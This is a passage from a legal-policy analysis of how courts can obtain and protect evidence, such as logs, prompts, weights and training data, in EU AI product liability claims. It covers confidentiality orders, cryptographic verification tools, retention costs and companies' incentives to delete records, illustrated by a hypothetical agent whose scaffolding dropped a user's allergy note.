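*Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (Rao and Crudo, 2025) puts the cost of collecting and preparing training data at up to tens of millions of dollars. A company has a weaker case for withholding its system prompt than its training data. A summary of the prompt is not enough, because a single sentence in the prompt can cause a harm. xAI has published Grok's prompts without obvious damage to its business.

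The developer has less need to disclose its training methods, because replays can show whether the update changed the outcome without showing why. It would have to reveal more if it relied on the development-risk defence, because it would need to describe the tests that failed to find the defect.

Commercial secrecy and security require different precautions. A commercial secret loses its value when a competitor learns it, and a court can punish a lawyer or expert who passes it on. Attackers will not obey a court order, so for model weights and filter rules it matters more where the files are stored and who can access them. Security risks can also fade. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, details of the old filter were less useful to attackers, unless other products had the same weakness.

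### Confidentiality in European courts

Under Article 9(3) and (4) of the Product Liability Directive, courts weigh trade secrets and the interests of third parties when they decide how much disclosure is proportionate. If a court orders a company to disclose a trade secret, Article 9(5) lets the court take measures to keep it confidential during and after the lawsuit. These can include limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing, and supplying redacted documents or transcripts (recital 45).

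A company therefore cannot refuse to disclose evidence merely because it is confidential, as the law firm CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) points out. *Product liability reloaded*, a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, describes trade secrets as an exception to disclosure under the German draft of September 2025. That seems too broad, because Article 9(5) would have no purpose if companies never had to disclose trade secrets.

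A court can apply the proportionality test by looking for the least revealing evidence that answers the question. The woman needs the part of the scaffolding that shortens prompts, but probably not the rest of the code. A request for the weights would be hard to justify if replays could answer the same question.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in its field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The directive does not prevent disclosure that other laws require. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, it lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings, but they must give access to at least one person from each party as well as the lawyers.

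Recital 45 of the Product Liability Directive mentions "a limited number of people" without setting that minimum, so it is less clear whether a court could show evidence to the woman's lawyer and expert but not to her. The court must respect her right to a fair trial, and she would have good reason to object if she could not read the instructions her own agent had followed.

Keeping the defendants' secrets from each other may be harder. The developer and the delivery company blame each other, and the developer may worry more about a customer reading its test results than about the woman reading them. A court could give access to the test results to the delivery company's outside lawyers and expert but not to its engineers. It would also have to keep secrets out of its judgment, since Article 19 requires Member States to publish final judgments of their appeal courts.

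CMS also foresees that some manufacturers may disclose more evidence than the claimant can cope with, to avoid the presumption of a defect that follows from withholding evidence.

### Lawyers-only access and inspection rooms

American judges can issue protective orders under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and these orders often sort documents into levels of protection. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), from the authors' lawsuits against OpenAI, has three levels: confidential, attorneys' eyes only, and source code. "Attorneys' eyes only" usually means that outside lawyers and approved experts may read a document but the lawyers' client may not.

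Companies tend to overuse these labels. In its *Discovery Order* in Kadrey v. Meta, another authors' lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that litigants "often designate every non-public document" as confidential. The judge agreed with the authors that needing Meta's consent to show a witness such a document would be an unreasonable burden.

Source code usually gets the strictest treatment. In Dow Jones v. Perplexity, in which two publishers are suing an AI search company, the two sides agreed on detailed terms. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated Source Code Protocol* (2026) includes these:

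- Perplexity provides two computers with no network connection at its lawyers' office in San Francisco, from nine to five on working days.
- Only the publishers' lawyers and up to six outside experts may use them, and they must leave their phones outside.
- They may take notes but may not copy code into them.
- They may normally request up to 500 printed pages for each version of the code, with no more than 25 consecutive pages.
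- Perplexity's lawyers may watch from a separate room to prevent copying, but may not listen or read the notes.

The protocol defines source code to include revision histories, test data and configuration files. Similar terms in the peanut case would let an expert find out when the delivery company changed the rule for shortening prompts. But the terms are designed for reading code. An expert who wants to replay an order needs a working model, and an offline computer loaded with source code does not provide one.

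Courts have adapted these arrangements for training data. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, also brought by authors, the two sides agreed in 2024 that reviewers would inspect the data on an isolated computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that reviewers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log. A magistrate judge adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

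The court later ordered OpenAI to produce a complete English dataset. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025), the court sealed details such as the dataset's size to protect OpenAI's proprietary information. It also ordered an updated security protocol to guard against a breach, which the parties had to file under seal as well.

A dataset can be hard to search even for people who have access to it. Rao and Crudo report that the plaintiffs in Tremblay cancelled a search for one book because it would have taken more than six hours. They suggest that a developer could supply a list of hashes for the works in its data, so that authors can check for their own. Hashes protect the data well but find only exact copies. In Kadrey, the judge limited discovery to the refined data and excluded the much larger raw collection, partly because Meta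 had documented how it prepared the data.

Inspection rooms suit publishers and groups of authors who can pay experts for weeks of work. The woman's claim may be worth only a few thousand euros, so sending an expert to San Francisco would make no sense. She needs cheaper ways to examine the evidence.

### Technical tools, from most to least revealing

| Tool | What the claimant's side learns | What stays hidden | Main cost | State in 2026 |
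|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted log | The text that remains | Whatever the company removes | Staff time or redaction software | Routine, but quality varies |
| Salted hashes, opened selectively | Chosen fields, and proof that nobody has changed them | All other fields | Very little per order, but the company must prepare in advance | Established in digital identity systems |
| Neutral expert on the premises | The expert's findings | The material behind them | The expert's fees | Familiar to courts; safety institutes have tested models in cooperation with developers |
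| Query access | The preserved model's answers | Weights and training methods | The expert's time, and keeping the old model usable | Technically simple; little court practice |
| Secure hardware | A result and the identity of the files that produced it | Weights | Suitable chips and engineering work | On sale, but open to physical attack |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether one precise statement is true | Everything else | Minutes to days of computing | Research on models far smaller than the leading ones |

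### Redacted logs and salted hashes

A company can remove its secrets from a log before handing it over, but the recipient cannot tell whether it removed too much. The judge found OpenAI's ChatGPT sample unusable. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI described the redactions in that sample as "intentionally robust". In the peanut case, a blacked-out line in the system prompt could be a sales slogan or an instruction not to ask follow-up questions. The company should label each redaction with the kind of information it covers, and the judge or an expert should check some of them against the original.

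Salted hashes make selective disclosure more reliable. When the agent handles an order, the software splits the log into fields and hashes each one together with a random string called a salt. It then sends the hashes to an outside timestamping service. In a dispute, the company reveals the relevant fields and their salts, so that anyone can recompute those hashes and compare them with the timestamped ones. Nobody can work out the contents of the other fields from their hashes.

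Without the salt, someone could guess a hidden field by hashing "peanut allergy: yes" and "peanut allergy: no" and seeing which result matched. The formats for the EU's digital identity wallets use the same method, so that people can prove their age without showing their address. The company has to choose the fields before it knows what the dispute will be about. If it hashes the whole prompt as one field, it must reveal all of it or none.

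### Neutral experts and query access

A court can appoint a neutral expert to examine the full records and report only the findings. CMS notes that explaining technical evidence has usually fallen to independent experts. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access programmes for investigators, either on the developers' premises or through special interfaces with technical support. They cite the British and American AI safety institutes' pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model as an example of cooperation.

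OpenAI took part in those tests voluntarily, and nobody was using them to claim damages. A developer facing a lawsuit may be less helpful, and an expert working on its premises depends on its staff to find and explain files. The claimant also has to trust an expert she did not choose. Her own expert should at least be able to propose tests, and the on-site expert's report should describe each test well enough for her expert to criticise it.

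With query access, the claimant's expert tests the old model by sending it prompts through an interface the developer provides, while the model stays on the developer's servers. The 300 replays of the peanut order would use three million tokens if each took 10,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the computing would cost $30, though the expert's time would cost far more.

A developer would struggle to argue that this access reveals trade secrets. Any paying customer could send prompts to the same model while it was on sale, and 300 answers are too few to train a good copy. The developer has a better argument if the model was never public or if the expert wants to switch off its safeguards.

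The terms should prevent the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test. The developer should identify the preserved version by its hash before the expert sends any prompts. For a replay, the expert also needs the other records, most of which the delivery company holds. Even then, the expert cannot see which model is answering through the interface.

### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

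Secure hardware can address that doubt. A secure processor encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the computer's owner cannot normally read it. It also signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, and that software can hash the model's files before running them. The expert gets the answers and evidence of which files produced them, but never sees the weights. Nvidia has offered such a mode on its data-centre chips since the H100.

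These guarantees are weaker when the developer owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from secure Intel and AMD processors using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has to its own servers. Courts could reduce the risk by having a neutral data centre run the test.

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else, and it does not depend on trusting a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, ties the developer to one set of weights. The developer can then prove that the model with those weights produces a certain result from a certain text.

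Producing such proofs takes a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. For a model of the same size, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to make a proof with zkLLM and 2.4 seconds to check it.

The estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer assumes a separate pass for every token. A model can process a finished text in one pass, so a proof about a saved answer should take much less time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to prove how well a committed model predicts a given text. For 512 tokens, it reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.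 These times come from benchmarks of the models' main operations, not from a complete audit.

In their method, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text. In the peanut case, the text could be the shortened prompt followed by a question about allergies. The developer would then prove what probability the old and new models each assign to that question, without revealing either model's weights.

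Such a proof would still leave gaps. Liang and colleagues use a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, and this copy might not produce exactly the same words as the model that handled the order. The proof also does not cover the agent's tools or scaffolding. Unless the developer lodged its commitment before the order, the claimant needs other evidence that this model was in use.

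Researchers are trying to reduce the computation required. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a method that commits to a model's calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and takes about 12 milliseconds to check. It is much faster because it opens only a sample of the calculation, but the sample reveals some of the model's weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work. Each proof is about 6.9 kilobytes, but that figure is for models about as wide as the smallest GPT-2, released in 2019.

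### Testing the four explanations without the weights

Nobody outside the developer needs to see the weights to test any of the four explanations in the peanut case.

- **The user never entered her allergy.** The delivery company opens the dated allergy field in her profile history, which contains her data and no trade secret.
- **The allergen page was out of date.** It opens the saved copy of the page, which the restaurant had already published.
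- **The scaffolding cut the note.** It opens the part of the prompt where the note should have been, along with the log entry for the removal. To learn whether the note would have prevented the order, an expert restores it and replays the order through query access.
- **The update changed the model.** The log identifies the version that handled the order, and the expert compares it with the previous one through query access.

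The update is the hardest to test because the developer has to keep the old model usable and let the expert query it. Explaining why the update changed the model's behaviour could require access to the weights and training data, for example to calculate influence scores. The woman doesn't need that explanation to win her case. If the two companies need it to decide how much each should pay, a neutral expert could do the analysis on the developer's premises.

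### Evidence that the company never recorded or mentioned

The claimant can still object that the company decides what to record and which records to disclose to the expert. Lodged hashes protect only what the software recorded. An expert may also examine every file in an inspection room without learning that a more useful one exists elsewhere.

The News Plaintiffs allege that something similar happened in their case against OpenAI. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data and proposed a secure room where the plaintiffs could search the data themselves. According to the News Plaintiffs, there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines, though the plaintiffs' lawyers said at the time that they had no reason to think this was deliberate.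 The two sides then spent three more months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run.

The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had already searched for their articles several times. They say they confirmed this only in April 2026, six weeks after the deadline for collecting evidence, when the court made an OpenAI witness testify again. OpenAI denies obstructing the process and defends the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it spent, according to MLex.

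Several measures would make omissions easier to detect. Comparing the log with other companies' logs can reveal missing events. If the company also lodges a list of the fields it records, anyone checking the log against that list can see which fields are missing. The court can also require a signed inventory of the company's data and search tools, so the expert knows what to ask for.

Questioning staff under oath can reveal information missing from every inventory, but it is slow and expensive. The News Plaintiffs say they went through at least 14 motions and 11 hearings before they got answers. An injured person could not afford that, and in much of Europe her lawyer would have no comparable right to question witnesses before trial.

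An expert with access to the working system can find some faults that nobody logged. If the delivery company never recorded what its scaffolding removed, the expert could run a long order history through the preserved scaffolding and see whether the allergy note disappears. This works for faults that the system repeats, but it cannot recover the restaurant's page as it stood that evening if nobody saved a copy.

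## How long to keep records, what it costs, and who gains from deleting them

A court can protect the private details and trade secrets in a log only if the log still exists when someone sues. Under the Product Liability Directive, people can sue years after the harm, but many companies delete prompts after a month.

### How long an injured person has to sue

The European Union's Directive gives a claimant three years to sue, starting from the day she knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and the company that could be liable (Article 16). National rules can pause or interrupt this period. Her right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, unless she has sued by then (Article 17).

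These periods start at different times. The three years can begin well after the injury, because a woman in hospital knows that she is ill but not that an app removed her allergy note. The ten years begin when the product is released, so someone injured in the tenth year may have only weeks to sue. Suppose the peanut order had happened in 2029:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The app reaches the market | 1 February 2027 |
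| The agent orders the noodles | 10 January 2029 |
| The company deletes the prompt under a 30-day rule | 9 February 2029 |
| She learns that the app was probably at fault | 10 June 2029 |
| A log kept for six months would expire | 10 July 2029 |
| Her three years end | 10 June 2032 |
| The ten years end | 1 February 2037 |

If she sued in her last week, the prompt would have been gone for more than three years.

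When an injury emerges too slowly for the person to sue within ten years, the limit is 25 years. This could matter for software that plans radiotherapy, because an excessive dose can cause cancer a decade or more later. The hospital may still have the patient's treatment records, but they may not include the software's log.

Only a substantial modification restarts the ten years. If the company made one in February 2032, claims about the modified version could be brought until February 2042. A claim about the 2029 order would presumably still expire in 2037, because the older version caused that harm. For most injuries, the company therefore only needs to keep each log until the version that handled the order is ten years old. If it is unclear whether an update was substantial, the company should assume the later date.

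The law professor Martin Schmidt-Kessel warns that the public may be underestimating how long a manufacturer stays responsible for a product it can still update. His statement appears in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (2026), a collection of expert statements on the German bill.

### What storage costs

A hypothetical service handles one million agent runs a day. Each run involves 50,000 tokens. The model generates a tenth of them and reads the rest, which are instructions, web pages and other text.

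- **Text.** The service processes 50 billion tokens a day. At 4 bytes each, they take up 200 gigabytes.
- **Likeliest alternatives.** For each of the 5 billion generated tokens, the company could save the 20 likeliest choices and their probabilities. At 6 bytes per choice, this adds 600 gigabytes a day.
- **Full distribution.** The model may choose from about 100,000 possible tokens. Saving a 2-byte probability for every one of them, at each step, adds 1 petabyte a day, or a million gigabytes.

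Large cloud companies list prices of roughly $20 a month per terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) for data that customers can read immediately, and $1 for archives that take hours to open. Prices vary by contract and region. The table gives the monthly bill once the company has ten years of records. It also includes a 32-byte manifest hash for each run and a weekly copy of the model, assumed to take up 2 terabytes.

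| Record | Total after ten years | Monthly bill, quick access | Monthly bill, archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest hashes | 0.12 terabytes | $2 | $0.12 |
| Text | 730 terabytes | $14,600 | $730 |
| Weekly copies of the model | 1,040 terabytes | $20,800 | $1,040 |
| 20 likeliest alternatives | 2,190 terabytes | $43,800 | $2,190 |
| Full distribution | 3.65 million terabytes | $73 million | $3.65 million |

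At an assumed $10 per million tokens, running the model would cost this service $15 million a month. Keeping the text for ten years would add about 0.1 per cent to that, even in storage that allows quick access. Keeping the full probability distribution for every token would cost nearly five times as much as running the model. It would also add little, since the 20 most likely tokens usually account for most of the probability. Many replays need neither the full distribution nor the top 20.

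The estimate for text assumes that the software saves each piece once. An agent often resends its whole history to the model at every step, so saving every prompt in full would make the log about ten times larger over 20 steps of equal length. The software can avoid this by storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash in later entries. Screenshots need more care, because one can take up as much space as all the text of a run.

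Mahale sorts the records by cost in a similar way. Numbering the steps, labelling the tools and recording software versions change the content of a company's records but hardly affect their size. The saved inputs, outputs and web pages grow with use.

The bills don't include the cost of the staff who secure the logs, answer requests and find the right entry years later. Keeping old models in working order can also be expensive, even though storing them is cheap.

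### When deleting records pays

A company may delete its logs quickly to protect its users' privacy, but it may also benefit from deleting them because they could help people who sue it. Suppose a developer faces 100 claims of €10,000 each, and its system was at fault in 40 of them. If the developer keeps full records, and such records always reveal the truth, it pays €400,000.

If the developer has no records, it pays whenever a court applies a presumption that it cannot rebut. If that happens in 25 claims, the developer pays €250,000, which is €150,000 less than if it had kept the records. If it happens in 60 claims, the developer pays €600,000 and would have been better off keeping them. Ignoring storage costs, keeping records saves the developer money only if the chance of losing a claim without them exceeds 40 per cent.

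A developer benefits from keeping records when its chance of losing a claim without them is higher than the share of claims in which it is at fault. That chance has to exceed 10 per cent for a careful developer at fault in 10 per cent of claims, and 70 per cent for a careless one at fault in 70 per cent. The developers whose logs would help claimants most therefore have the most reason to delete them.

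Nobody yet knows how high this chance is under the Directive, because courts have not decided cases under the new rules. It could easily be below 40 per cent, since routine deletion before a lawsuit does not seem to trigger the presumption that applies when a defendant withholds evidence. Some injured people will not sue if a lawyer tells them they have no evidence.

Even if the chance were exactly 40 per cent, the money could go to the wrong people. If the presumption were unrelated to actual fault, on average 16 of the 40 deserving claimants would win, the other 24 would get nothing, and 24 undeserving claimants would be paid. The developer would also have less reason to improve its system. Halving the rate of fault would save it €200,000 with full records, but nothing without them if courts still applied the presumption equally often.

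The model leaves out several benefits of records. Engineers need them to find faults, and a developer can use them to recover money from other companies that share the blame. If records let it recover €100,000 from its suppliers, keeping them would pay once the chance of losing without them exceeded 30 per cent.

The developer would do best by keeping the 60 logs that clear it and deleting the other 40. If courts applied a presumption in a quarter of those 40 claims, it would pay only €100,000. Courts therefore have good reason to treat selective deletion more harshly than deletion on a fixed schedule. Businesses know that their own files can hurt them. In its statement to the Deutscher Bundestag, the DIHK warns that a documented failed test can count against a company unless the file also shows what the company changed afterwards.

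### Why silence is not proof of guilt

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why hiding bad evidence should not work. Suppose five companies each have the log of one accident. Anyone who read the five logs would put the chances that each company's system was at fault at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The judge knows these figures, but not which company has which log.

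1. If all five stay silent, the judge assumes the average, 50 per cent, for each. The companies at 10 and 30 can do better by showing their logs, so they do.
2. The average for the other three is now 70 per cent, so the company at 50 also shows its log.
3. The average for the last two is 80 per cent, so the company at 70 does the same.
4. Only the company at 90 is still silent, and the judge can work out why.

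The argument assumes that showing a log costs nothing, that nobody can forge one, and that the judge knows every company has one. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that the argument fails without the last assumption.

If five more companies with the same range of fault had deleted their logs on a routine schedule, the judge could not tell them from companies hiding a log. The companies at 10, 30 and 50 per cent would still show theirs. The seven silent companies would be the five with no logs, whose fault averages 50 per cent, and the two hiding logs at 70 and 90 per cent. The average for all seven would be about 59 per cent, so the two hiding logs would do better than if they showed them. If the judge treated silence as proof of guilt, the five without logs would suffer too.

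Numbered log entries and hashes stored with a third party can help a judge tell a hidden log from one that never existed. They do not help when a company openly deletes everything after 30 days, because a missing log is then no evidence of what it contained. A judge might still be suspicious of the short schedule, since careless companies gain more from it, but a company that wants to protect its users' privacy would choose the same one.

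### Five ways to discourage deletion

| Remedy | How it changes the company's choice | Main objection | Burden on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retention duty | Forbids deletion for a set time | Keeps data about many people who were never harmed | Security and staff more than storage |
| Presumption for missing records | Makes having no records more expensive | Some companies pay for harm they did not cause | One lost log could mean a ruinous claim |
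| Hold after an incident report | Forbids deletion once someone complains | Too late if the log has already gone | Someone has to notice the complaint and act |
| Deposit with a third party | Puts deletion outside the company's control | Gives thieves one large target | A regular fee |
| Insurers' conditions | Makes insurance depend on records | Insurers can also gain from missing evidence | Higher premiums or no cover |

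Of these, only a fixed duty reliably protects people who don't yet know they have a claim. Mahale proposes keeping logs as long as technical documentation, which would mean ten years for high-risk systems in the EU. That would roughly match the Directive's ordinary expiry period, but not the 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. It would also mean keeping a great many private conversations, and Mahale acknowledges not having analysed how the proposal fits with data-protection law. A firm with 1,000 runs a day would pay about $15 a month to keep ten years of text in quick-access storage, but would find it harder to pay for someone to protect the data and answer users' requests.

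If courts presumed facts against a developer whose records were missing, each company could still choose how long to keep its records, but it would bear the risk of not having them. To change a careless developer's choice, the presumption would have to cover causation as well as the defect, whereas the Directive's presumption for withheld evidence covers only the defect. Suppose a court presumed a defect in all 100 claims, but claimants could prove causation in only 35. The developer would pay €350,000, which is less than the €400,000 it would pay if it had kept full records.

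The argument against such a presumption is that a company that was not at fault would have to pay if it could not prove this, and logs also disappear through fires, software faults and the bankruptcy of a hosting company. Lawmakers could not protect small firms by capping what they owe, because Article 15 of the Directive forbids national limits on liability to the injured person. A Member State acting alone probably could not add the presumption to its product liability law, because Article 3 rules out stricter national provisions.

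The Directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover money from a small software firm that supplies a component of its finished product. The DIHK and the law professor Gerhard Wagner both want the German statute to confirm that standard contract terms can include such a waiver. The injured person could still sue the small firm, but the waiver gives the firm less reason to keep records, so the manufacturer should ask for access to the firm's logs in return.

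A hold after an incident report costs little. If one run in 10,000 led to a complaint, the hypothetical service would freeze 100 logs a day, and ten years of their text would cost less than $2 a month to store. American courts already expect something similar once a lawsuit is foreseeable. A European rule could require a hold for any complaint that identifies the order and describes an injury. A hold would not help people who discover the harm too late or don't know which company to contact. A company could also make complaints hard to submit, and a small firm might overlook one.

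In the German debate, the consumer federation vzbv asked for a right to obtain evidence before going to court. Wagner sees little practical need for one. He expects companies to show their evidence voluntarily to discourage hopeless claims, because a court could order them to disclose it anyway. That is plausible for the 60 logs that clear the developer in the incentive model, but much less likely for the other 40, which the developer could still delete on schedule while the claimant was looking for a lawyer.

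A third party could store encrypted logs and release them under a court order. This would prevent selective deletion and prove that a log existed, so a judge could draw conclusions from a refusal to open it. The logs could also survive the company's bankruptcy. But the company would still decide what to deposit, and the third party could suffer a breach or lose the keys. The Directive's disclosure duty does not extend to third parties, so the deposit contract should let the company retrieve its logs but not delete them early. The logs would then arguably remain at the company's disposal, so a court could order the company to hand them over.

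Insurers could require logs as a condition of cover and adjust the requirement to the risk, asking more of a medical app than of one that recommends films. They need information about past incidents to set premiums. Once a claim arrives, however, an insurer, like the developer, has little reason to insist on records if their absence reduces what it has to pay. If the insurer refuses to pay because the developer broke the logging condition, the injured person may be left with a claim against a firm that has no money.

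Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026), a forecast from a trend-scanning service, predicts that insurers will change their prices for product and technology cover from 2028, and that established companies with good documentation will gain an advantage over their rivals. It gives no premium figures, so it is weak evidence, but it is reasonable to worry that smaller competitors will be at a disadvantage, because a new firm has few past records to show an insurer. The Directive does not require manufacturers to have insurance. Wagner suggests compulsory cover for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, some of whom reportedly could not pay a large claim. The European Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030.
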